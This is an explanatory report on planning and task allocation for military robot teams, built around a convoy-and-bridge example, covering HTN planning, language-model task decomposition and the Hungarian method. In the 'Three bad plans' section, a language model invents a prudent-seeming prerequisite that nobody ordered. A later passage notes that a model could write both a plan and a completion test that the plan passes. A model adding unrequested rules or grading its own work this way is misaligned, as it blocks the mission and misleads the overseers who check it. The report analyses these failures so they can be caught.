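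Even then, checking a goal at the end only rules out bad plans. An HTN planner still cannot use an action unless some method leads to it. It is also easy to make mistakes when translating goals into tasks. According to Shivashankar and colleagues, a common one is to turn "achieve A and B" into "achieve A, then achieve B", although the plan for B may undo A. For example, a single robot covering the north approach would leave it uncovered when it moved to cover the south. In 2000, the organizers of the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP because a faulty translation of a problem had led it to return a wrong answer.

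### Decomposing goals instead of tasks

A hierarchical goal network has the same layered structure, but it consists of conditions to bring about. A method's subtasks become subgoals, each of which is a statement about the world. For the bridge, the methods might be:

- To have the town supplied: get the convoy across the river, then have the town supplied.
- To get the convoy across, if the bridge is standing: have the north approach watched, have the south approach watched, then have the convoy across.
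- To get the convoy across, if there is a track to the ford: have the ford tested and found safe, then have the convoy across.

The last subgoal repeats the goal because an action, such as driving to the town, still has to achieve it. In the definition used by Shivashankar and colleagues, a planner can deal with a goal in three ways. If the goal is already true, the planner does nothing. If an available action makes part of the goal true without making another part false, the planner can add that action to the plan. Otherwise, it can use a method whose final subgoal contributes to the goal, and work through the subgoals in order.

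When the bridge collapses, the bridge method no longer applies, so the planner switches to the ford. The new plan doesn't include watching, because watching was only a subgoal of crossing the bridge. Planners of this kind assume that actions succeed, so if the robot finds the ford too deep, the team has to plan again. The planner shows only that a trip to the ford would serve the purpose. The team needs a separate rule for whether it may go without asking.

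Shivashankar and colleagues proved that any plan from such a planner achieves the goal, provided the descriptions of the actions are correct. They also compared their planner, GDP, with SHOP2 on five puzzles and transport problems, four of them well known and one they wrote. The two took similar times on most of them, but GDP's models needed 1,120 symbols in total, against 2,138 for SHOP2. Most of the difference came from one problem, which involved moving and stacking crates (360 symbols against 1,279). On the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, GDP's model was nearly twice as long as SHOP2's. When they shuffled the order of the methods, SHOP2 solved nothing, while GDP did just as well as before. They credit GDP's result to the fact that its methods never applied at the same time, and expect it to do worse after shuffling on problems where several apply at once.

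Authors can still write bad goals in a goal network. The same paper proves that any totally ordered HTN problem has an equivalent goal network, and the proof works by inventing a fact for each task that means "this task is finished". An author in a hurry can do the same thing by accident. For example, "the patrol is complete" is written as a goal but only restates a task. A useful goal describes something that the convoy or the town would notice.

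The bridge record contains both tasks and goals, so a planner that accepts only one is a poor fit. Goal task networks, which *GRAVITAS* (2019) uses for autonomous systems, allow both in the same hierarchy.

A causal link is another way to keep the reason for a step. It has three parts: a step that makes a condition true, the condition, and a later step that needs it. Two links in the plan for the ford would be:

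- (test the ford, *the ford is safe*, the convoy drives through the ford)
- (the convoy drives through the ford, *the convoy is across*, the convoy drives to the town)

Planners use these links to find conflicts. If another task would send the drone away from the north approach before the convoy has crossed, that task breaks a link, and the planner has to reorder the steps or find another plan. The links also show the reason for each step, so anyone who wants to know why a robot is measuring the river can follow them from the ford to the town.

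The "in order to" entries in the bridge record serve a similar purpose to a planner's causal links, but a person wrote them. A planner derives its links from preconditions and effects, which prevents some mistakes and allows others. For example, if whoever wrote the preconditions for the crossing forgot to include watched approaches, the planner would leave out the task of watching the road.

Older planners with military applications already had some of this. SIPE, the forerunner of SIPE-2, and O-Plan both combined decomposition with a search for ways to achieve goals. In 1994, O-Plan's developers described its second version as an architecture for command, planning and control. That same year, Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau published a cleaner mathematical account of HTN planning, which most later research followed. Shivashankar and colleagues observe that in this account decomposition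 is the only way to build a plan, so even a task defined as achieving a goal needs a method. Researchers could now prove properties of HTN planning, but the definition of a plan no longer included the reasons for its tasks.

### What a planner can guarantee

In 1996 Erol, Hendler and Nau proved that the existence of a plan is undecidable in general, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every HTN problem, whether it has a solution.

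No program can always determine whether a plan exists if tasks can be recursive and only partially ordered. Methods resemble the rules of a grammar, with compound tasks as phrases and actions as words. Partial ordering lets the planner interleave the actions of two recursive tasks, and preconditions can force the two sequences to match step by step. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore also determine whether any two context-free grammars have a sentence in common, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do that.

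Restrictions on the methods restore decidability. Aiello and Georgievski tabulate the main cases:

| What the methods allow | Can a program always decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|
| Any compound tasks, partially ordered | No |
| Any compound tasks, totally ordered | Yes, though the time needed can grow exponentially or worse |
| No task that can contain itself (acyclic) | Yes |
| At most one compound task in each network, in a fixed position (regular) | Yes |
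| Only primitive tasks | Yes |

The bridge methods are acyclic and totally ordered, so the planner always finishes. An operator could introduce a cycle without noticing, for example by defining "patrol" as "go round once, then patrol". Limiting the depth of decomposition ensures that the planner still finishes.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. According to *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), the basic questions remain NP-hard even when every task is already primitive, so no known algorithm answers all large cases quickly.

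When commanders approve an outline plan and leave the details for later, they assume that the details can be worked out. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines when this assumption is safe. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, every abstract plan has a workable refinement, so the planner never has to change the abstract plan.

Their results concern an older style of hierarchy in which the planner first ignores some preconditions and later inserts actions to satisfy them. In one of their examples, a robot plans to go from one room to another without considering whether the door is open. That is safe if the robot can always open the door. Bacchus and Yang give a polynomial-time test for the property. Every hierarchy that passes the test has the property, but so do some that fail.

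The outline plan "send the convoy by the ford" does not have this guarantee. If the ford is too deep, the planner has to abandon the outline, because no robot can make the river shallower.

Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* works out what this costs. Suppose a planner has *b* options at each step and the finished plan has ℓ steps. Searching directly takes work of the order of *b*^ℓ. Now let the planner use *n* levels, each making the plan *k* times longer, so that ℓ = *k*ⁿ. If every abstract plan is refinable and the gaps between its steps can be filled independently, the work falls to the order of

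$$b^k k^{n-1}.$$

If each abstract plan has *B* possible refinements, and each refinement has a probability *p* between 1/*B* and 1 of being refinable in turn, planning over *n* levels takes (*pB*)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much work as in the ideal hierarchy. With three options per step and four levels, each doubling the number of steps, the finished plan has 16 steps. Direct search for that plan takes about 43 million units of work, while the ideal hierarchy takes 72. If *B* is 10 and half the plans are refinable, the hierarchical planner takes about 9,000.

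So an imperfect hierarchy can still be well worth using. The worst cases fall in the middle of the range of *p*, where plans look promising for several levels and then fail. When *p* is very low, they fail early. Bacchus and Yang also found that a hierarchy usually works better if refinement becomes more likely at lower levels. This is a reason for people writing methods to deal with the likely deal-breakers first. The planner should check the depth of the ford near the top of the hierarchy, before it works out which robot drives where.

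### Planners for robot teams

The closest military example is a planner for CoHoMa II, a challenge that the French Army ran in 2022. Four operators in an armoured vehicle had to get it through dangerous ground, using six ground robots and three drones to look for traps, which were red cubes a metre wide. *Multi-Robot Task Planning to Secure Human Group Progress* (Godet, Lesire and Bit-Monnot, 2023) describes the planner, which suggests what each robot should do. An operator approves or changes every plan before it goes to the robots, and confirms each obstacle they report because their detectors produce false positives.

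In the planner's model, the humans can move along a stretch of road only if a drone and a ground robot have both explored it and no obstacle affects it. In the first version, the only top-level task was for the humans to reach a certain place. The problem had no solution, because the robots needed to explore and the humans' task didn't include exploring. The researchers therefore gave every vehicle a "freedom" task, which allows it to move and explore as the plan requires. The planner could then find useful work for the robots based on what the humans' movement required.

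This worked but was slow. In an example with one drone and one ground robot, the planner needed 334 seconds for the first plan, then 328 and 309 seconds to replan as the robots found obstacles. The researchers made three changes. They removed repeated recursion from the methods, which cut the tree for a journey from 2 + 3·4ⁿ nodes to 2 + 10*n*, where *n* is the depth of decomposition. At a depth of five, this reduced the tree from 3,074 nodes to 52. They counted a robot's trip as one move, however many junctions it passed. They also replaced the task "go to location 8" with the condition "the humans are at location 8 at the end". The planner then found the same plans in 14, 14 and 9 seconds.

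The last change is the most interesting for nested intent because it moves the purpose from the task list into a condition. Godet and his co-authors made it only to save time, and they timed all three changes together, so its contribution is unclear. They also assumed unlimited batteries, and the timings do not show how the planner would perform with all nine robots.

HDDL cannot express durations or deadlines, so the French team used a different formalism. *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation* (2026), which plans missions for underwater vehicles, notes that hierarchical planning with time constraints still has no widely accepted standard language. This gap matters for the bridge, where the difficulty is timing the tasks around 18:00 and nightfall. Parimi added timelines to an HTN planner so that robots sharing equipment can meet deadlines, and tested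 it on two simulated robot arms that share a rail.

MutRoSe, the framework built by Bernd Gil and colleagues, puts a tree of goals above the HTN methods. A "perform" goal only requires the robots to carry out the plan, whether or not it brings about the intended state. An "achieve" goal has a condition that must be true afterwards. In their example, robots clean hospital rooms and then move the furniture, and the condition is that every room is prepared. An "achieve" goal is close to what nested intent needs, but "perform" is the default, so the mission has no stated purpose unless the designer chooses "achieve".

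The researchers modelled four hospital missions from a public collection. The people who wrote the missions confirmed the models, and MutRoSe decomposed all four correctly. Speed depended heavily on where the alternatives were. MutRoSe decomposed 200 pickups of dirty dishes in about two seconds when the alternatives were inside the HTN methods. When they were among the goals, it took 0.6 seconds for five food deliveries and 394 seconds for ten, and it ran out of memory at twenty. The researchers suggest planning deliveries in batches of five. This would work for meals, but at the river it could mean planning the ford without considering the bridge.

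*Extending HTN to planning and execution control for small combat unit simulation* (2017) is the nearest case involving echelons. In it, a simulated company commander directs three platoons. The software plans only the part that suits the current situation and handles failures as they occur.

More recent systems do more to revise their goals. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) uses an HTN planner both to produce new goals from a higher objective and to carry them out. Each goal has one test for success and another for whether it has become unachievable, and the agent drops the goal when either test is met. With a test such as "no convoy can cross here", the team at the bridge would stop watching the road once that became true.

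They tested the approach in batches of 100 simulated runs, in which a slow and a fast aircraft surveyed 15 areas. When one aircraft could not finish an area in time, a central controller could give it to the other. As communications became less reliable, the controller reassigned fewer areas and the aircraft surveyed less ground.

*HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising robot fleets, planned a nine-task mission in 1.36 seconds. The operator could add, cancel and reprioritize tasks during the run. The fleet replanned 12 times and finished the enlarged set of tasks in 180.4 seconds.

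All these planners depend on an accurate picture of the situation. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that hierarchical planners and their relatives typically assume the model already agrees with the record of what has happened so far. If the planner hasn't been updated to show that the bridge is gone, it will send the convoy there even with a perfect goal network.

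### Recognizing a bad decomposition

A missing method is the easiest fault to find. The planner reaches a compound task, finds no method that applies, and either backtracks or fails. If the operator had written the goal network without the ford method, planning would fail as soon as the bridge collapsed. During a mission, the robots may stop. When the agent built by Rizzo and colleagues has no plan, it stays idle until the situation changes. An operator can look for this fault in advance by setting each assumption in the record to false in turn and checking that every important task still has a method.

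An unrefinable task is harder to diagnose, because methods exist and their preconditions hold, but every attempt fails further down. If the wheeled robot broke down, "watch both approaches" would become unrefinable. M1 would still apply, and the planner would send the drone north in its model, then find no method left for the south. In a large problem, the planner usually runs for a long time without an answer. MutRoSe's twenty-delivery problem produced much the same symptom, but because it had too many good combinations. Trying a smaller version of the problem helps to tell the two causes apart. Five deliveries worked in MutRoSe, so the methods were sound. If one robot and one approach still give no plan, the fault is probably in the methods or the state.

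The worst case is a plan that completes every subtask but does not achieve the purpose, because the planner still reports success. The log at the bridge would list two watched approaches and an open radio link. Catching this failure requires comparing the result with the purpose.

Rizzo and colleagues tested such a comparison in a simulated sea rescue. A boat that can carry two people collects 18 survivors from the coasts of nine islands, and waves can wash its passengers overboard on the way back. One version of the boat delivers whoever is left and continues searching. The other compares the number of people it should have aboard with the number it delivers, and goes back to look for anyone missing. With unlimited time, the version that checked saved many more people once waves covered at least 10 percent of the sea, although it took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two did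 almost equally well, and checking helped slightly only in the roughest water.

The check therefore has to come early enough for the team to act on the result. The convoy needs 24 minutes to drive from the bridge to the ford, so finding out at 18:00 that it has not crossed would be too late.

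## Breaking the purpose into tasks with a language model

A hierarchical planner can send a robot to the ford only if someone has already written a method for doing so. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can turn the operator's paragraph into a list of tasks without any methods. It has some of a lieutenant's background knowledge, such as that trucks need firm ground, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text. It also makes mistakes that a planner can't make, so most robot systems use it for only part of the job.

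### From the operator's paragraph to moving robots

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models*, built a fairly typical pipeline:

1. The model rewrites the operator's text to fit a template prepared by an expert.
2. It lists the separate tasks and works out which depend on which.
3. It arranges them in a behaviour tree. The leaves are robot actions, and the branches specify whether those actions run in sequence or in parallel.
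4. It picks the tasks that can start now and writes code for them, mostly by calling ready-made functions for choosing goals, assigning them to robots and moving.
5. The robots run the code. When a task finishes or a trigger occurs, the model updates the tree and goes back to step 4.

For the bridge, the tree would have the drone watch the north approach and the wheeled robot watch the south in parallel. Each node's fields include constraints, triggers, a finish condition and hints, but there is no field for a purpose. The purpose is best put in the condition that ends the whole mission. "Every truck is across the river" would preserve the company's purpose, which "both approaches watched until 18:00" leaves out.

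Huang and his co-authors ran nine missions five times each with GPT-4.1. The missions involved visiting places, following targets and herding moving objects. The system succeeded in 42 of 45 runs with the template and 35 without it. Without the template, the model was more likely to miss details the operator had left implicit. The template raised the average cost per mission from 18 to 20 cents.

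Other systems use the model only as a translator. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the model turns each instruction into a small structured record of its type (add a task, report an obstacle or change a priority) and details such as coordinates. Ordinary software then updates the map, reassigns the tasks and writes a logic formula for each robot that fixes the order of its stops. It combines the formula with the map and searches for a route that satisfies both. Adding a task takes about five seconds in simulation. But if the operator typed "the bridge is down and the town still needs its water", the model would probably record an obstacle, because none of the three types can express a purpose.

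Some systems have the language model write the logic formula itself, which takes care. Take the record's rule that no truck enters the ford until a robot has found it safe. An obvious translation into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, is

$$(\neg\,\text{enter})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{safe},$$

where U means "until". In this notation, "until" also requires the second condition to come true eventually. On a normal day, with the bridge standing, the planner would therefore have to send a robot 6 km to test a ford that nobody needs. The right operator is "weak until", which allows the test never to happen. The two formulas differ by one symbol, and an operator who doesn't read logic has little chance of noticing.

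### One planner, a negotiation or a small onboard network

In a central design, one model plans for the whole team. In *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025) gave their central model deliberately incomplete missions, such as establishing communications and surveying for damage after a storm. The model lists subtasks and their dependencies, software checks whether each subtask is feasible, and an optimizer assigns the subtasks to robots. The model revises the list as the robots report what they find.

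*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to missions with no natural end. Its language model can hand some drones over to a separate search program. Each time the model plans, it receives a new summary of the situation instead of the full history. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025), a central model also divides the work, but each robot has its own language model that writes the robot's code and selects which events to report.

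Robots can also negotiate how to break the purpose into tasks. In *D-VLC* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one robot proposes subtasks, and the others check these against their own abilities and what they can see, rejecting work they cannot do. At the bridge, a drone that could see the trees might reject the south approach before being sent there. Once the robots agree, each makes its own plan and shares map updates and requests for help.

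In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language*, Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues (2025) use a large model only before the mission. The model breaks many sample tasks into automata, diagrams showing which event moves a robot from one subtask to the next. The researchers train a small network to follow these diagrams and a second one to steer the robots through each subtask. Every robot carries both networks, so the team can work without a connection to the large model.

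| Design | Study | Trial | Compared with | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Ravichandran and colleagues | Up to four types of robot, in simulation and outdoors | Earlier language-model planners, in simulation | 87.5% of real-world missions; nearly twice the earlier planners' rate in simulation |
| Central, with a model on each robot | Borate and colleagues | Three real robots recover a dropped object | No other system | 9 of 10 trials |
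| Central | Mendoza and colleagues | Simulated city fire with 14 groups of people to rescue, five runs | Rebuilt versions of the two systems above | 98% of people rescued, against 89% and 32.5% |
| Negotiated | Zhou and colleagues | Two drones and a robot with an arm search three simulated sites, 30 trials per method | Robots that choose where to look from the map alone | 77–90%, depending on the model, against 67% |
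| Distilled | Sebastián and colleagues | Four simulated robots find and carry two casualties, 20 trials per version of the task | Two larger trained models, and a 70-billion-parameter model used live | 100% within 800 steps, as for the other trained models; 0% for the live model |

The missions are too different to rank the designs by these figures. The system built by Borate and colleagues did well at recovering a dropped object and badly in the fire, but the version tested in the fire was one that Mendoza's team had rebuilt without some of its features.

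The baselines also limit the conclusions. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, both kinds of team shared the same communication and capability checks, so the comparison measures how well a model chooses where to look and gives little evidence about negotiation. The weakest of the five models succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 20 for the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

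The live model's score of zero is also misleading. It gave sensible orders for finding the casualties, but it issued instructions only once every 20 steps and could not keep two carriers moving together. Central designs avoid this problem by leaving movement to ordinary controllers.

The distilled network has only 160,000 parameters. Limited to 250 steps, it finished half its runs, while a model 168 times larger finished 54 percent. Rewording the orders did not change its average. When the researchers randomly suppressed a fifth of the event signals, its success rate fell to 42.5 percent.

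The network learns to ignore events that don't belong to its task, which is a weakness for nested intent. A robot looking for a blue flag should ignore most other things, but one watching a road needs to respond if the bridge collapses. Unless the training tasks included a collapse and a trip to the ford, the network has no suitable subtask to switch to. It would be a good fallback when the radio link is lost, provided the operator had anticipated the need to use the ford.

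For the bridge, a central model at the company's post is probably the best starting point, because news from the convoy and the battalion arrives there. Negotiation helps the robots find out who can do what, but it won't correct a mistaken idea of the purpose that they all share.

### What the model adds

A language model helps mainly because it can suggest tasks that nobody listed. In an illustration of their storm mission, Ravichandran and his co-authors show one robot acting as a radio relay while others explore. When the team finds a person, the model adds a subtask to assess whether the person is injured, although the order asked only for communications and a damage survey. At the bridge, a model that knew about the convoy might suggest telling the drivers about a fallen tree, an implied task that the operator would otherwise have to work out.

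A model can also start from a reason when no one has given it a task. In a simulated hospital, a user told the system built by Borate and colleagues "I am hungry", and two robot arms and a four-legged robot brought a meal. When the user changed their mind, the robot carried the food back. This was a demonstration with an easy purpose, but a conventional planner would have needed someone to turn the user's statement into a goal first.

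Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested a harder case in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, asking whether models could work out goals a person had left unstated. They generated planning puzzles in which the robot knew only some of the person's goals. The model also saw the plan the person expected the robot to follow, which was based on the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. From this information, the model had to name the full set of goals.

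Among the models that completed enough puzzles to compare, the share of exact answers ranged from 1 to 52 percent, depending on the model, the type of puzzle and the wording of the prompt. On puzzles about satellites, a slight change of wording lowered one model's share from 12 percent to 1 percent. These were fairly small open models, and the goals were combined at random, with no common-sense connection. A leading model should find a purpose like "the town needs water" much easier to infer. Still, an operator who knows the higher purpose should write it down instead of relying on the model to guess.

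### Three bad plans for the bridge

Language models can invent prerequisites. Asked to help the convoy cross, a model might add a seemingly prudent rule that the trucks must wait for an all-clear from both robots. The convoy has only five minutes to spare, so if one robot's radio failed, ten trucks could miss the 18:00 deadline while waiting for a message that nobody had ordered. Sikes and Sreedharan found a related fault. One model added unwanted goals to 82 percent of its answers on block-stacking puzzles, with an average of four extra goals. The better models did this in 3 to 39 percent of cases.

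A model can also leave out a constraint. Suppose the bridge collapses and the model sends the convoy straight to the ford. The plan serves the town, but it omits the rule that a robot must test the ford first. The safest remedy is to have software attach every hard constraint in the original record to every plan, instead of relying on the model to include them.

The hardest mistake to spot is a sensible plan for the wrong purpose. For example, after the collapse, a model might prioritize the 18:00 deadline, as the planner does when its penalty for lateness is too high, and advise the convoy to go home.

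Giving the model a reason can itself cause this kind of error if the reason is wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for software agents, includes tasks in which the user offers a plausible but mistaken explanation of a problem. These tasks are based on an earlier observation that agents often follow such explanations even when the evidence points to another cause. If the operator wrote that a fallen tree had stopped the convoy, when in fact the bridge was out, the robots might waste time looking for the tree.

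Errors in perception lead to bad plans as well. *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025) used one model to describe an overhead picture of a simulated contest between ground robots and a second to plan from the description. The system won 80 to 83 percent of its contests, against 56 to 72 percent for the alternatives. But when the first model described the positions of two robots incorrectly, the second gave them poor orders. If a description puts a tree across the north road when it is actually across the south road, the planner can't detect the error unless it can check.

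### Checking the breakdown

The simplest checks compare the plan with a list of what the robots can do. The software used by Mendoza and colleagues checks that every action and place exists and that the dependencies contain no loops. The system built by Ravichandran and colleagues also checks preconditions, such as whether a robot can see and reach the object it must inspect. Both send the model an explanation of any errors so it can try again.

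These checks catch impossible plans, but all three bad plans for the bridge are possible. The robots can send an all-clear, the trucks can drive into the ford, and the convoy can go home. To catch those mistakes, a planner or simulator has to test the finished plan against the battalion's goal and the hard constraints, both with the bridge standing and without it. To find invented prerequisites, the operator can delete each unfamiliar task in turn and rerun the plan. If the convoy still arrives safely, the task may be unnecessary.

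In the pipeline by Huang and colleagues, the language model writes both the robots' code and the test for whether the mission is complete. If the model gets the mission wrong, it could write a bad plan and a test that the plan passes. A person should therefore write the test, or at least read it.

Clarifying questions can catch a misunderstanding earlier. *OntoPlan* (2026), a study of robot task planning, sorts responses to impossible instructions into four kinds: a request for clarification, a plan for the wrong goal or object, a plan that cannot run, and no plan. The test had only ten impossible instructions. Two of the systems could not ask for clarification and mostly returned no plan. A plan for the wrong goal is worse than no plan because the operator may approve it.

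Models seldom ask questions without being told to, and none of those tested by Sikes and Sreedharan did. When the prompt told them to ask, and another model that had been given the goals answered, they performed much better on some types of puzzle. The interface built by Li and colleagues requests details that the planner lacks, such as a location. An operator at the bridge should also have the model ask about priorities, for example, "If the convoy cannot cross by 18:00, should it still try to reach the town?"

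Human approval is the last check, but a tree that lists only actions is hard to judge, since "fly north" and "start watching" look equally reasonable whether or not the bridge is there. The operator needs to see the purpose each task serves, as in the record's "in order to" entries, and any task the model added should stand out. Nobody has shown how much this helps. Huang and his co-authors, for instance, counted a run as successful only if it needed no human intervention, so we can't tell from their results what an attentive operator would have caught.

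### Current military tools

Armed forces already use or test language models for planning, but mostly to prepare options for people. In July 2026 the U.S. Army took an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT to its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the tool generates and compares courses of action and is meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Leaders at several echelons can direct its software agents by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, the program's manager, says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team is a major scientific hurdle.

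A larger project, Agent Network, uses software agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

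Some developers prefer smaller, specialized models. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes Edgerunner AI's WarClaw, a tool that former operators and other experts trained on military tasks. Its makers want to give users more control than a large general-purpose model allows.

In all these cases, a human officer reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it and can supply the purpose if the model missed it. A machine team that turns text directly into movement has no such officer, so success with planning assistants is only weak evidence that the team will interpret its orders correctly.

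### The missing experiment

None of the robot studies described here compared giving a model the task alone with also giving it the purposes one and two levels up. The central practice of nested intent therefore remains untested for language-model planners, although the experiment would take fairly few resources to run in simulation.

The closest evidence comes from a simulated fire by Mendoza and colleagues, in which one of the comparison systems stopped searching once it had seen every part of the city, even though people kept appearing. They tried a prompt explaining that a fire was spreading and that people leaving their homes needed an escort, but performance remained poor, though they give no figure. In their own system, the model resumed searching when the prompt showed how old each observation was.

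This may mean that stating a reason does little good, or that the comparison system had too few chances to act on it. That system called its planning model only when something happened, about 14 times per run, compared with 32 for the researchers' own system. If no robot is looking, nobody reports new events, so the model is rarely called. A purpose probably has to come with current information and regular chances to reconsider the plan. For example, the team at the bridge must know that the town needs water, and must also be prompted to reconsider its plan when the convoy is late.

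Zhou and colleagues took a related but different approach, in which robots keep the original instruction alongside the agreed subtasks and check completion against it. This way, an overly narrow breakdown is not the only record of the mission. This is a good idea for nested intent, but their ablation tests, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, did not cover this feature.

A direct test would give the same model three versions of the bridge order: the task alone, the task with the company's purpose, and the task with both purposes. The bridge would collapse in half the runs. Researchers would count how often the town got its supplies and how often a robot left for the ford while the bridge was still standing. They would also need a version padded with irrelevant text, because prompt length alone can affect the result. In the fire simulation, replacing the full history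 with a short summary raised the share of people rescued from 83 to 98 percent.

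## Dividing the tasks among the machines

Once a planner or language model has produced a list of tasks, allocation software decides which robot does each one. It usually scores every pairing of a robot with a task, then looks for the set of pairings with the highest total. This calculation is quick for a small team, and mathematicians have understood the simplest version since the 1950s. But adding up the scores assumes that each task is useful by itself, and watching one approach to the bridge may be no use unless another robot watches the other approach.

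### The number behind each choice

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, call this number utility. Each robot *R* estimates two things about a task *T*, on the same scale: the quality *Q* of the result it expects, and the cost *C* in battery, time and other resources. Its utility is

$$U_{RT} = \begin{cases} Q_{RT} - C_{RT} & \text{if } R \text{ can do } T \text{ and } Q_{RT} > C_{RT} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

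A robot that would do a job with quality 20 at a cost of 10 therefore ties with one that would do it with quality 15 at a cost of 5.

At the bridge, trees hide the south road from the air, so the drone scores zero there. The utilities might be:

| | Watch north | Watch south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 9 − 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Wheeled robot | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

An allocation is "optimal" if no other allocation beats it on these estimates. If the estimates are wrong or incomplete, the optimal allocation can be a bad plan. Gerkey and Matarić warn that the effects of anything missing from the utility can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

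### Eight classes, one of them easy

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems using three criteria. The first is whether a robot can do only one task at a time (single-task, ST) or several (multi-task, MT). The second is whether each task needs exactly one robot (single-robot, SR) or some need more (multi-robot, MR). The third is whether the team can only assign robots for the moment (instantaneous assignment, IA) or has enough information about later tasks to plan a schedule (time-extended assignment, TA).

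| Class | An example on the convoy's road | Finding the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | One robot watches each approach | Easy |
| ST-SR-TA | Two robots inspect a dozen culverts, one after another | NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | Several robots push a fallen tree aside | NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | Robots form and re-form groups to clear a series of trees | NP-hard |
| MT-SR-IA | Robots watch a road and relay radio messages at once | Same problem as ST-MR-IA, with robots and tasks swapped |
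| MT-SR-TA | The same, on a timetable | Same problem as ST-MR-TA, with robots and tasks swapped |
| MT-MR-IA | Robots look out for several kinds of trouble, some of which need two viewpoints | NP-hard |
| MT-MR-TA | The same, on a timetable | NP-hard, and Gerkey and Matarić knew of no good approximation |

Although dividing tasks among robots is NP-hard, a small team with few tasks can check every option. Three robots can divide five culverts, and order their visits, in 2,520 ways, which a laptop can check almost instantly. With 15 culverts there are about 178 trillion ways, so the software needs a shortcut, such as assigning the first batch of tasks optimally and then giving each remaining task to the best robot that is free.

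### A central assignment

The easy class has an exact solution, the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. One computer collects all the utilities and works through the table. For the drone and the wheeled robot, the steps are:

1. Subtract every utility from the largest one, 8, to show what the team gives up with each pairing. The drone's row becomes 2, 8 and the wheeled robot's 0, 2.
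2. Subtract the smallest number in each row from the whole row. The drone's row becomes 0, 6, and the other stays the same.
3. Do the same with the columns. The south column loses 2, which leaves 0, 4 for the drone and 0, 0 for the wheeled robot.
4. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and each column. Here they are the drone in the north and the wheeled robot in the south, for a total utility of 12.

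In larger tables, step 4 may fail. The computer then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible, subtracts the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered number, adds it to every number where two lines cross, and repeats step 4.

A greedy method would take the best available pairing, then the best of what is left. It would send the wheeled robot north for 8 and leave the drone with a road it cannot see, for a total of 8. The hierarchical planner made the same mistake at the bridge and had to backtrack. In this class of problem, a greedy method always gets at least half of the optimal total, and anecdotally it often does much better.

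Gerkey and Matarić examined six well-known robot systems and found that most of them used the greedy method or something close to it, though they were described very differently. They saw little reason for small teams to settle for the greedy method. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, which was slow even in 2004, the Hungarian method took under a millisecond for tens of robots and under a second for 300. They recommend a central calculation for teams of up to about 200 robots. The robots can broadcast their utilities and each run the same calculation, so the team doesn't have to depend on a single vulnerable computer.

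Tasks are harder to assign well when they arrive one at a time. If the software can't reassign a robot once it has a job, the greedy method guarantees only a third of what could be achieved with perfect foresight, and no other method can guarantee more without a forecast of later tasks. An operator who expects new orders from the company should therefore let the software reconsider its earlier assignments.

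### A sequential auction

An auction spreads the calculation over the robots. A robot's bid is usually the extra distance it would have to travel to add a task to its route, and no money changes hands. Cheating is not a concern because the designer decides how the robots bid.

In a sequential auction, the robots bid on all the unsold tasks in each round, and the lowest bid of the round wins its task. The robots then work out new bids, taking into account what they have already won, and continue until nothing is left. Dias, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006*, give an example with two robots and four places to visit:

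| Round | Robot 1's bids | Robot 2's bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 86, B 91, C 23, D 37 | A 90, B 85, C 41, D 27 | Robot 1 wins C |
| 2 | A 107, B 109, D 21 | A 90, B 85, D 27 | Robot 1 wins D |
| 3 | A 109, B 107 | A 90, B 85 | Robot 2 wins B |
| 4 | A 109 | A 21 | Robot 2 wins A |

Robot 2's bid for A falls from 90 to 21 in the last round because A is close to B, which the robot already has to visit. The two routes total 150, the lowest possible. If the robots had auctioned all four places at once using their first-round bids, each would have won one place in each neighbourhood, and the routes would have totalled 264.

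A sequential auction can miss the best answer because it never reassigns a task once it has been sold. In a larger example by Dias and colleagues, it came close, with a total of 280 against an optimum of 271, while auctioning all the tasks at once gave 427.

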